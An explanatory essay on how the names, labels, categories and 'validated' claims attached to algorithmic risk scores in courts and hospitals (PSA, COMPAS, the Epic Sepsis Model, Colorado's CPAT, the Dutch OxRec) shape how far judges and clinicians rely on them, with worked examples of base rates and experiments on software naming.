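# How the presentation and naming of algorithmic risk scores affect the people who use them

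## What algorithmic risk scores are and what it means to rely on them

An algorithmic risk score is a number, produced by a fixed rule or a statistical model, that represents how likely an event is for one person. Courts in the United States use such scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Usually a judge, a probation officer or a nurse reads the score and then decides what to do. The prediction always comes with a name, often with an assurance that researchers have "validated" the tool (roughly, checked its predictions against what happened), and usually with a word such as "high" or a suggested course of action. Presentation means everything about how a score reaches its user apart from the prediction itself. Whether presentation changes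 what professionals do is a separate question from whether the scores are any good.

### From past cases to a recommendation

Two American tools serve as examples throughout. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that prisons, probation departments and some sentencing courts use to predict reoffending. Northpointe, now Equivant, first developed it in 1998. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a points scale used between arrest and trial. The philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013.

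Developers start from old cases whose outcomes they know. For the PSA, they gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, but only about half were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool. In the others, the records were incomplete or the person had stayed in jail. People held in jail cannot miss a hearing, so the weights are based only on data about people whom judges had chosen to release.

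Statisticians then work out which facts were associated with the outcome, and how strongly, and base each fact's weight on that strength. The method is usually older and simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. In their review of research on court risk assessment in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard technique for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. They could find only one real-world example of modern machine learning in the field, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

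Because the PSA's points are public, anyone can score a case. Take an invented defendant, Mr Pruitt, aged 21, whom police have arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him these points for failure to appear (FTA), new criminal arrest (NCA) and new violent criminal arrest (NVCA):

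| Factor | Mr Pruitt | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge pending at arrest | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court in past two years | Once | 2 | 1 | – |
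| Missed court longer ago | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result on the report** | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

The last row depends on cut-off points. For new arrest, a total of seven or eight points becomes a 5, and five or six becomes a 4. If Mr Pruitt were 23, he would lose the two points for youth and drop to a 4.

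COMPAS uses more inputs, and its weights are not public. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the formula for violent reoffending only in outline. The score is a weighted sum of the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with school and work, and record of breaking supervision rules. Both ages have negative weights, so being younger raises the score, and the effect is large. In Northpointe's example, a 51-year-old man with several arrests for violence, who was first arrested for any offense at 33, ranks in the third-lowest tenth of offenders by risk. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would rank in the eighth-lowest tenth.

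The raw COMPAS total is a decimal that is hard to interpret by itself, so the software ranks it against a reference group of offenders (the "norm group"), divides the ranking into ten equal parts, called deciles, and reports the decile in which the person falls. On the main risk scales, deciles 1 to 4 are "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". A decile is a rank, not a probability, so its meaning depends on the norm group, which each agency picks for itself. Northpointe warns in its guide that if the norm group consists of very violent people, a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence.

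Agencies cannot set the cut-off for "high" risk by statistics alone, so the label may partly reflect their budgets. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What Is Risk Assessment*, a guide from the US Department of Justice, says there is little empirical guidance on cut-offs and advises agencies to consider their resources, since labeling more people high-risk than an agency can supervise is of little use.

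Turning a category into a recommendation is also a policy choice. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, a court system must write a Release Conditions Matrix before it starts using the PSA. This local table matches scores to conditions of release, so two counties can recommend different conditions for the same score of 5.

### Discrimination, calibration and base rate

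Three properties describe how well a score predicts, and a tool can do well on one while failing on another.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank people. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Lansing (2012), in *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, followed 16,303 people on probation for two years and found an AUC of 0.71 for the COMPAS recidivism scale, which is typical for the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier systematic review in which six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, had AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

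Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives a thousand people a 10% risk, about a hundred of them should have the event. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks people, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. A scale can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for some groups. In New York, Lansing found that actual rearrest rates were close to expected rates across the deciles, but that the scale substantially overestimated rearrest for people from their mid-forties upwards and somewhat underestimated it for those aged 16 to 18.

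The base rate is the share of a population in which the event occurs, and it affects how often an alarm is correct. Sepsis, for example, is rare among hospital patients. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, well above the 0.64 to 0.73 of the six pretrial tools. But when they set the alarm threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

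At Oregon Health & Science University, about 64 visits in 1,000 involved sepsis. The alarm, set to catch 60% of those cases, also went off in 12% of visits without sepsis. That makes roughly 38 true alarms and 112 false ones, or one true alarm in four. With the same error rates, a hospital where only 18 visits in 1,000 involve sepsis would have 11 true alarms and 118 false ones, or about one true alarm in twelve. MetroHealth in Cleveland had a base rate that low but did better than this, because the model was better there at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at one site to 37 at another. A patient with a score of 30 would have set off the alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two sites.

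### The layers of presentation

Mr Pruitt's seven points now have to reach a judge, and they pass through several layers on the way.

The judge first sees the name "Public Safety Assessment", which refers to neither arrests nor estimates. A name can also imply that a score has been validated. Britain's National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a points scale for deteriorating hospital patients. OCB Media, which built the online training for NEWS, instructs hospitals not to use that name if they alter the scoring, because the earlier validations would no longer apply.

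More often, the claim of validity is explicit. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research describes the PSA as a source of "research-based information" and recommends that courts use a "validated" tool. Northpointe's guide introduces COMPAS as "a validated fourth generation risk and needs assessment instrument". Neither description includes an AUC, the population on which the tool was validated, or the date of the validation.

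Mr Pruitt's judge gets a score of 5 out of 6 rather than the 7 points out of a possible 13, and neither figure is a probability. On the scale that federal pretrial officers use, which runs from 1 to 5, fewer than 20% of people in the top group pick up a new charge, according to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment*, so the natural reading of a 5 as something like an 80% chance is unsafe. The wording around a number can also change. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explained that higher scores meant "a greater level of risk"; by 2020 the official text said that lower scores meant a greater likelihood of "pretrial success". The term "new criminal activity", used in the *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), became "new criminal arrest", which is more accurate because police records show arrests, not crimes.

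A category replaces the number with a word or a flag. Mr Pruitt has no violence flag; suppose that his county also prints "high" beside a 5. A Bureau of Justice Assistance guide shows, apparently unintentionally, how much a category can matter. Its fictitious offender has a score of 6, and 60% of people with that score reoffended. But scores from 6 to 8 are grouped as high risk, with an average reoffending rate of 80%, and the guide then gives his chance of reoffending as 80%. Because he is at the bottom of the band, the category overstates his risk by 20 percentage points. The same score can also have different labels on different scales. On a COMPAS report, decile 5 is "medium" for recidivism and "highly probable" for substance abuse.

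The third layer, the recommendation, is a suggested action. Suppose the county's matrix pairs a 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for new arrest with "release with monthly reporting". The judge may then adopt the suggestion without forming any view of the risk. In British hospitals, the recommendation appears with the two layers before it. In the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), a total of 7 or more, the word "high" and "urgent or emergency response" share a table row. But one hospital alert in the systematic review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* contained only the words "NEWS Alert Score of X, Bed XX", and staff had learnt beforehand how to respond.

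Some risk scores come with warnings against relying on them too heavily. The PSA's documents state that it "does not replace judicial discretion", and Northpointe cautions that its scales identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court required written cautions when COMPAS is used at sentencing.

Finally, the timing of a score matters, as does the information shown with it. Mr Pruitt's judge might read the report before the hearing, or only after hearing the lawyers and forming a view. The sepsis score is updated repeatedly, with a median of 93 predictions per patient at the Michigan hospital. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to list all nine factors next to the results. This is good for transparency, but it also means a judge could count Mr Pruitt's pending charge twice,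 once on its own and once as part of his score of 5.

### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

Trust is a person's stated confidence in a system. Reliance is how far the person's judgement or decision moves towards the system's output. A judge can tell an interviewer that she has no faith in the Public Safety Assessment and still set stricter conditions when she sees a score of 5, and only the stricter conditions affect the defendant.

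Experimenters often measure reliance with the weight of advice. They ask for an estimate, show the score, and ask again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge puts Mr Pruitt's chance of a new arrest at 30%, a tool then gives 60%, and she settles on 45%. Her weight of advice is (45 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the tool's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the score, 1 means she adopted it fully, and a negative value means she moved away from it. The formula is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, and when the two are close, small changes in her final estimate produce large changes in the result.

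The formula cannot show whether 0.5 is too much reliance, because that depends on how often people like Mr Pruitt are arrested again. If 55 in 100 are, the judge's first estimate was off by 25 points and her final estimate by 10, and adopting the score would have reduced the error to 5. If the true figure is 35 in 100, her first estimate was off by 5 points and her final estimate by 10, and adopting the score would have increased the error to 25. Reliance helps when the score is more accurate than the person's own judgement. Over-reliance is the harmful case, in which someone follows a system's output where it is wrong and their own judgement would have been better. Detecting it takes many cases, because one person who is not arrested again does not refute a 60% prediction.

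Reliance is harder to measure in real courts because judges do not record an estimate before seeing the score. Researchers mostly count overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation) or compare decisions made with and without a score. Agreement alone is weak evidence of reliance. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges agreed with 84% of recommendations to detain and 47% of recommendations to release, according to Human Rights Watch figures reported by The Appeal. The judges may have relied on the tool selectively, or they might have detained most of those people anyway.

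### The hypothesis and its rival

The hypothesis under test is that labels such as "validated" and "risk assessment instrument" give a score scientific authority, so people rely on it more, regardless of its actual validity. There is some reason to take this seriously, since the Bureau of Justice Assistance recommends risk assessment partly because decisions guided by it "can be viewed as more defensible and credible". But the agency's belief that scores impress people is not evidence that they do. A study would need to change the label while keeping the score the same, then measure whether decisions change. To show that the authority is undeserved, it would also need to find that the label increases reliance on a poor tool as much as on a good one.

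Professionals might instead ignore or distrust scores, in which case the label would hardly matter. Northpointe told its users to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi examined what courts have done and found high rates of override and "at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions". Their finding concerns the effect of introducing scores at all, and a small average effect could still hide differences between judges who follow a score closely and others who never look at it.

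## What "validated" and "risk instrument" mean, and what they leave out

A validation is a study of how well a tool's predictions match outcomes. If they match poorly, the tool's owner can still truthfully say that researchers have validated it. In March 2024 slides about the CPAT-R, a Colorado points scale for people awaiting trial, Adams County (2024) said that validated tools "accurately assign pretrial risk". This wording treats "validated" as a status that a tool either has or lacks.

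"Validated" also covers tests that differ greatly in strictness. In an internal validation, developers test a tool on the same population they used to build it. In an example from the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?*, they take 1,000 past defendants, build the tool on 500 and test it on the other 500. An external validation uses new people, from a later period or another place, and the results are usually worse. When researchers tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Differences in how varied the patient groups were explained only about a third of the drop.

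### Why some statisticians reject the word

That example comes from *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023). They argue that a good result shows only that a model worked for certain patients, in one place, at one time. Patients and measurements differ between places and change over time, so nobody should expect the same performance elsewhere.

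Patients can differ greatly even when they have the same disease. In a study of women with ovarian tumors at 17 centers, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centers had a malignant tumor, compared with 10% at the other centers, and every model tested ranked patients by risk more accurately at the specialist centers. A model for predicting COVID-19 deaths did worse, with about 65 deaths for every 100 it predicted across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. For a new group of patients, the researchers' 95% range was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted, so a hospital adopting the model could not have known whether it would overstate deaths fourfold or miss nearly half of them.

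Measurement causes subtler problems. One research team trained a model to detect hip fractures on X-rays and got an AUC of 0.78. When they compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other respects, and whose X-rays came from similar scanners and had similar priority on the order form, the AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance. Much of what the model had learned was apparently about the circumstances of the X-ray, which vary between hospitals.

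A model's predicted risks can become less accurate over time, and people who check only its AUC may not notice. EuroSCORE predicts deaths after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, it predicted a death rate of 5.6% at the start, when the actual rate was 4.1%, and 7.6% at the end, when the actual rate was 2.8%. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Acting on a model's predictions can also make them less accurate. If doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some deaths, fewer of those patients die than it predicted.

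Van Calster and colleagues want more validation, and they accept that good, consistent results from dozens of recent studies in varied settings would be reassuring, though not a guarantee. Taken literally, then, their title sets a standard that no empirical claim could meet. Their evidence is more useful. It shows that performance varies a lot between places and that calibration is usually more fragile than discrimination, yet claims of validity often rest on the AUC alone.

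The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by three American professional bodies, treats validity as the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Suppose a county has good evidence that people with high scores miss more hearings, but nobody has tested whether the score predicts danger. That evidence supports sending those people text reminders, but not jailing them as dangerous.

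The Council of State Governments (CSG) Justice Center applies this view to criminal justice. Its guidelines for tools used after conviction state that predictive validity is a property of the assessment results, not of the instrument. Two probation offices could use the same form and get results of different quality because one trains its staff better or keeps fuller records. The guidelines therefore recommend a local study, for which about 500 people would probably be enough, and a new one at least every five years. They also set minimum standards, under which an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70 counts as "good" and 0.71 or higher as "excellent". Yet even these guidelines refer to instruments "already validated" elsewhere, which treats validity as a property of the instrument.

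### One tool in two counties

A difference in the base rate alone can greatly change what a label means. Suppose a tool flags 70% of the defendants who would be rearrested if released (its sensitivity) and leaves unflagged 70% of those who would not (its specificity). Two counties each use it on 1,000 defendants. In the first, 30% would be rearrested if released, and in the second, 10%.

| | First county | Second county |
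|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| Will be rearrested | 300 | 100 |
| – of whom flagged "high risk" | 210 | 70 |
| Will not be rearrested | 700 | 900 |
| – of whom flagged "high risk" | 210 | 270 |
| **Rearrest rate among "high risk" people** | **50%** | **21%** |
| **Rearrest rate among "low risk" people** | **16%** | **5%** |

The general formula is:

rearrest rate among flagged people = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

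For the second county, that gives 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. The same tool classifies 70% of people correctly in both counties, and an official in either could truthfully describe it as "validated" and "70% accurate". But the risk for a "high risk" defendant in the second county (21%) is much closer to that of a "low risk" defendant in the first (16%) than to that of a "high risk" defendant there (50%).

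The tool still has some use in the second county, where people it flags are about twice as likely to be rearrested as the average defendant. The Bureau of Justice Assistance makes a similar point about corn seeds. If only one seed in ten would grow, a guide that picks a good seed half the time is impressive. Whether a 21% chance of rearrest is high enough depends on what the county does with the people it flags. It may justify a phone call, but it is a weak reason for jail, since about four out of five of the people jailed would not have been rearrested. In practice, sensitivity and specificity would also differ between the counties, so the gap could be wider or narrower than in the table.

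### What "validate" means in California law

A legislature could require a tool to reach a set level of accuracy before anyone may call it validated. California considered a similar rule but did not adopt it. SB 36, the state's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools, requires agencies to validate any tool they use at least once every three years, with recent local data if they have them. The enacted law defines "validate" as using scientifically accepted methods to measure a tool's accuracy and reliability, and any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

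The final law's definition of "validated" only requires an agency to "measure" how its tool performs, so an agency that correctly measured an AUC of 0.51 and a large racial disparity would have validated its tool. An earlier draft by the California Legislature was stricter. It required scientific methods to have demonstrated that the tool assessed risk accurately and reliably and that it minimized disparate impact. Like the final law, the draft gave no number, so somebody would still have had to decide what counted as accurate.

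A sensible argument for the weaker definition is that requiring tools to succeed would give agencies a reason to commission flattering studies, whereas requiring agencies to measure and publish the results lets other people evaluate the tools. SB 36 also requires agencies to publish each tool's factors, weights and validation studies. But a judge who hears that a tool "meets the state's validation requirement" may well assume that it passed a test.

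The law led to the Pretrial Pilot Program's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021), in which California's Judicial Council, the policymaking body for the state's courts, tested the Public Safety Assessment and several other tools. Its analysts reported AUCs in the "good to excellent" range for nearly all outcomes, but also found some statistically significant differences by race, ethnicity and gender in two of the tools and called for further research. They could use only 23,353 of 134,253 assessed bookings, because the person had to have left jail before trial and the case had to have finished. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about people whom judges kept in jail or whose cases were slow. The analysts had too few cases to validate one tool, the VPRAI-O.

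### "Instrument", "actuarial" and "fourth-generation"

Other common terms also suggest more than they establish. "Instrument" is psychologists' neutral word for any standard questionnaire. Outside psychology, it suggests something like a thermometer, which measures an existing condition, whereas a risk score is a forecast. "Evidence-based" has no fixed threshold, so the term can describe a tool supported by only one weak study.

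The fullest critique of this vocabulary is in *Criminal Justice System Risk Assessment Models*, a series of briefs from the National Council on Crime and Delinquency (NCCD), an American research organization. Its author, Baird, objects particularly to the word "actuarial". Actuarial work uses data to choose the factors in a scale and how much each one counts. He argues that many tools described as actuarial do not qualify, because they include items with little or no relationship to reoffending. He also objects to "criminogenic needs", a standard term for problems such as unemployment or drug use, because it implies that these needs cause crime, when researchers have often found only a modest correlation.

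Baird mainly criticizes the language of "generations", as in Northpointe's description of COMPAS as a "fourth generation" instrument. The first generation is unaided professional judgment. The second consists of tools that use only fixed facts, such as past convictions. Third-generation tools add circumstances that can change, such as employment, and fourth-generation tools are said to help match people to suitable programs. The labels are harmless as descriptions of what the tools contain, but Baird points out that people expect a sixth-generation smartphone to be better than a fifth-generation one, and they may assume the same of risk tools.

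The manual for one fourth-generation tool, the LSI/CMI, concluded that prediction had improved with each generation. It reported predictive validity, here a correlation with reoffending, of 0.26 to 0.46 for second-generation tools, an average of 0.36 for a third-generation tool, and 0.41 for the LSI/CMI itself. These figures don't support the conclusion, because the highest correlation, 0.46, belongs to a second-generation tool, and the third-generation average is the midpoint of the second-generation range.

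Baird also found a flaw in studies that compared newer tools with an older system from Wisconsin. The older system added points for past assaults so that those offenders would get close supervision, whatever their chance of reoffending. Researchers counted these points as part of the risk prediction, which made the older system look less accurate than it was.

Baird co-wrote a 1979 study of the Wisconsin system he defends, so he is not a neutral observer, but his arithmetic is easy to check and is correct. His explanation for why agencies switched is less certain. He attributes the spread of the newer tools mainly to promotion, and by 2014 the Wisconsin-based model had almost disappeared. That fits the hypothesis that impressive labels increase the use of a tool regardless of its quality. But agencies may also have wanted the newer products' training and case-planning features, and Baird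 has no comparison that would separate these motives. His evidence also concerns administrators choosing a product rather than judges reading a score.

### Value choices behind "high risk"

Where "high" begins depends on values as well as budgets. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a statement signed by more than 100 organizations, argues that the label "high risk" presents a value judgment as neutral data. The signatories also warn that these tools give the justice system an "undeserved imprimatur of impartiality". That claim is close to the hypothesis tested here, but they offer no experiment to support it.

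Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, put numbers on the value judgment. They used records from Broward County, Florida, that show each defendant's COMPAS decile and whether the person reoffended within two years. For a test group of 1,440, they asked what would happen if a judge jailed everyone at or above a given decile:

| Jail everyone at or above | Jailed, but would not have reoffended | Released, but reoffended | Total errors |
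|---|---|---|---|
| Decile 4 | 577 | 73 | 650 |
| Decile 7 | 239 | 275 | 514 |

Lowering the line from decile 7 to decile 4 prevents 202 mistaken releases but causes 338 more mistaken detentions. A judge who prefers the lower line is in effect accepting about 1.7 mistaken detentions for each additional reoffender detained. Some people would find that reasonable and others outrageous, and data about defendants can't settle the disagreement. A line at decile 9 produces the fewest total errors, but choosing it is also a value judgment, because it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad.

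Engel and colleagues conclude that COMPAS is biased against defendants in general and that legislators should decide the balance openly. The first claim goes further than their evidence, because a decile score doesn't by itself send anyone to jail, and Northpointe's manual leaves it to users to decide what level of risk is a problem. They also treat deciles 4 and 7 as the start of "medium" and "high", although by their own account those bands begin at 5 and 8, so their table doesn't show exactly what would follow from jailing everyone with either label. They are still right that a judge can't learn from the word "medium" or "high" how many errors of each kind would follow from acting on it. Finding out whether judges do act on the word requires experiments and court records.

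### Colorado: a tool that "validates" at close to chance

The CPAT-R replaced the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool (CPAT), which was built in 2012 from the records of 2,000 defendants. By 2017, 25 of the state's 64 counties were using the CPAT. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project Final Report*, tested it on 3,386 cases from seven counties. The AUC was 0.58 for either a new arrest or a missed hearing, 0.54 for each of those outcomes alone, 0.54 for a new violent arrest, and 0.51 for an arrest for domestic violence or breach of a protective order. The margins of error for the last two figures included 0.50, the score of a coin toss.

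The study nevertheless stated that "the CPAT validates for all pretrial outcomes". Its summary explained that validated tools score between 0.50 and 0.75, but a score of 0.50 is no better than chance. Only 51 people in the sample had a new violent arrest, too few to show whether the tool predicted violence weakly or not at all. Instead of saying that the tool "validates" for violence, which many judges would consider the most important outcome, the study should have said that nobody had shown the tool to predict it.

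Terranova and Ward reported the low figures and used them to argue for a better tool, the CPAT-R, which reached an AUC of 0.65 in a pilot. The new tool's top category is still easy to misread. In the final version, 74% of people in the highest of four risk categories had no new arrest, compared with 78% in the category below and 97% in the lowest. The tool identifies a very safe group well, but it separates the other three groups much less clearly.

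In October 2020, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Colorado wrote to officials about the study. Its letter criticized the weak predictions but put discrimination first. The ACLU said that Black and white defendants missed a hearing or faced a new arrest at similar rates, 30% to 31%, yet the CPAT wrongly predicted failure 1.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. It also said the CPAT made this error 1.5 times as often for homeless people as for people with housing.

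In March 2021, the chief judge of the district that includes Mesa County responded by withdrawing the local bond guidelines, which had made some use of the CPAT (Flynn, 2021, *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)*). He quoted the ACLU's assertions about discrimination and acted "given the assertions", without making findings of his own or mentioning the AUC. He did not ban the tool. County staff could still file reports with recommendations, and judges could still consider any information they thought appropriate. The guidelines were withdrawn even though the tool had been called "validated", but the order is not evidence that poor prediction was the reason.

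Whether these tools discriminate is disputed. Terranova and Ward reported minimal bias by race and gender in their final version, though larger differences remained between people with and without housing. NAPSA's *Pretrial Assessments Bias and Disparities* (2024), a review by the professional association for pretrial agencies, found that most studies of such tools detected no bias or disparity. NAPSA has an interest in that finding because its members run these tools, and the ACLU has an interest in the opposite finding.

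After the 2020 study, an interviewee in Law Week Colorado's *What Will be the Future of Pretrial Assessment?* expected "the end of the CPAT as we know it". But *Collaboration to Improve Pretrial Risk Assessment Earns National Recognition* (Kern, 2024) reported that the developers of the revised version had won national recognition. The Adams County slides on how "accurately" validated tools assign risk are also from 2024. They introduce a tool with an AUC of about 0.65.

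### Epic: two definitions of sepsis

The developer of the first Epic Sepsis Model and an outside team got very different results when they tested it. Epic and University of Colorado Health had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) later tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of US hospitals were already using it.

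In the study, the model's AUC was 0.63. In a commentary on the study, Habib (2021) wrote that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alarm in 83% of stays without sepsis. Since sepsis occurred in only 7% of stays, about 12% of alarms were correct. In 1,000 stays, the model would catch about 23 cases of sepsis, miss 47 and raise about 158 false alarms.

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that "Epic isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic's definition relied on hospital billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. If so, both AUCs could be correct, each for a different outcome, and a nurse who heard only that a "sepsis model" had been validated would not know which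 outcome it was.

Epic has since released the second version, which did much better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 in the four-site study from 2026. The product name did not change, so readers can easily attribute one version's results to the other. The rule against using the NEWS name for an altered scale guards against this mistake.

### OxRec: a correct formula in faulty software

A validation study tests a formula, not whether an agency later enters it into its computers correctly. Since 2018, the Dutch probation service has used OxRec, a tool that predicts reoffending, when preparing advice for prosecutors and courts. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security reported three faults in the service's software. The inspectors concluded that, because of these faults, the tool had made no correct predictions since its introduction. They estimated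 from computer simulations that in about 21% of cases a correct calculation would have put the person in a different risk category, usually a higher one.

The inspectors did not examine how far the wrong scores changed the advice or the courts' decisions, so the 21% is not a share of wrong sentences. They did find that the service's training material described the scores as support only. But an internal podcast told staff that their own judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, and in some situations the service encouraged them to adopt the result. The service also explained too little for staff to recognize when a score was less reliable. For seven years, it told staff to trust the scores over their own judgment while its software was calculating them incorrectly.

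The inspectors found no software faults in three other scales, used around the world for male sex offenders, but researchers had validated only one of them on Dutch offenders, with data from 1995 to 2002. The probation service has begun a program of improvements. It includes research into whether OxRec's use of income and neighborhood discriminates indirectly, according to official answers to questions in the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

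### What validation is still worth

Defenders of risk scores can accept all of this and still reasonably reply that imperfect testing is better than none, and that judges' intuition has usually not been tested at all. The Bureau of Justice Assistance argues that an empirical and objective assessment can improve on decisions based on professional judgment alone. The Colorado case supports part of this argument, because people could criticize the CPAT only after a validation study had measured its errors, and the same study led to a better tool. No comparable study has measured how well Mesa County's judges would predict unaided, and they might do worse than 0.58.

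Judges might also do better than the tool, and a validation study cannot settle that because it measures only the tool. The evidence comparing the two is less favorable to the tools than defenders tend to assume. Engel and colleagues cite research in which COMPAS predicted no better than untrained members of the public, at least under comparable circumstances. The defenders' argument therefore strongly supports doing validation studies and preferring a tool with good local results to an untested one. It gives much weaker support for using the word "validated", which applies equally to a tool with an AUC of 0.54 and one with an AUC of 0.92.

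An obvious remedy is to give users the validation results instead of the word "validated". California's law requires agencies to publish their validation studies, but it does not require anyone to show judges the figures. In American hospitals, the federal HTI-1 rule, which the Department of Health and Human Services published in January 2024, goes somewhat further. It requires developers of certified health-record software to make available to users plain-language information about the predictive tools they supply, including any external validation and its results. The rule sets no minimum level of performance, and the information does not have to appear beside the score. If nobody has validated a tool externally, the software may state that the information is unavailable. In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, the department proposed to remove it.

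## Experiments on what a system is called and who certifies it

Users who never see a tool's validation results have to assess it partly by its name and by who vouches for it. Several research teams have varied the name or the endorser while keeping everything else about the system the same. They mostly recruited members of the public and described imaginary systems to them, so their results are better evidence about first impressions than about how a judge uses a real score.

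### Ten names for decision software

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) provides the widest comparison of names. In its first experiment, 397 people, mostly British, each saw one of ten terms that researchers have used for decision-making software: algorithm, automated system, artificial intelligence, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, technical system, robot, or sophisticated statistical model. Given no other information, they rated how tangible, complex, controllable, familiar, humanlike and competent whatever the term brought to mind seemed.

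The names gave people very different impressions. Participants thought of "artificial intelligence" as more complex than a "computer" and as more humanlike than most of the alternatives. The choice of name accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 36% of the variation in how tangible it seemed, which is unsurprising, since people can touch a computer but not an algorithm. It accounted for 18% of the variation in perceived competence, the property that matters most here. "Artificial intelligence", "computer" and "computer program" all scored relatively high on competence, while "decision support system" and "sophisticated statistical model" scored especially low. Apart from the word "sophisticated", those last two are probably the most accurate descriptions of tools like COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, so describing these tools accurately may make them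 seem less competent to the public.

The same participants also judged how well the system would perform thirteen tasks, including medical diagnosis and predicting whether criminals would reoffend. The scale ran from 1 (worse than a human) through 3 (as good as a human) to 5 (better than a human). The name made no detectable difference to these ratings, and the largest gap between "artificial intelligence" and any other term was 0.14 points. The task mattered far more. Ratings averaged about 3.7 for identifying faces and about 2.55 for predicting reoffending, so on average people expected software to be worse than humans at a task courts use it for.

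Langer and colleagues suggest that asking participants for a comparison with humans may have hidden an effect, because participants could have taken every term to mean just "not a human". The analysis also estimated a single effect for each name across all thirteen tasks, so a name that raised expectations for some tasks and lowered them for others could have appeared to have no effect.

Something similar happened in the second experiment, in which 622 people read a short story about a decision-maker that either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated call-center staff by analyzing the content and tone of their calls. The story called the decision-maker "a manager" or used one of six of the earlier names for a system, which always acted without human intervention. In the call center, participants trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than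 "artificial intelligence", and they considered the "algorithm" and the "statistical model" fairer. (Langer and colleagues describe these as overall differences, but because of how they coded the regression, the estimates apply only to the call center.) "Sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings of the six system names for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning maintenance. When the researchers measured procedural justice with seven questions instead of one, the name had no effect.

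Langer and colleagues took both stories from an earlier experiment by Lee, who had found no significant difference between people's trust in a manager and their trust in an "algorithm" to assign work. They got the same result for "computer program" and "robot", but participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager under the other four names, including "algorithm". Langer and colleagues conclude that the word researchers choose can determine whether a replication succeeds. Word choice can't explain why they didn't reproduce Lee's result with "algorithm", because Lee used the same word, though it may matter in other replications. Also, finding a significant difference from the manager for one name but not another doesn't show that trust differed between the two names.

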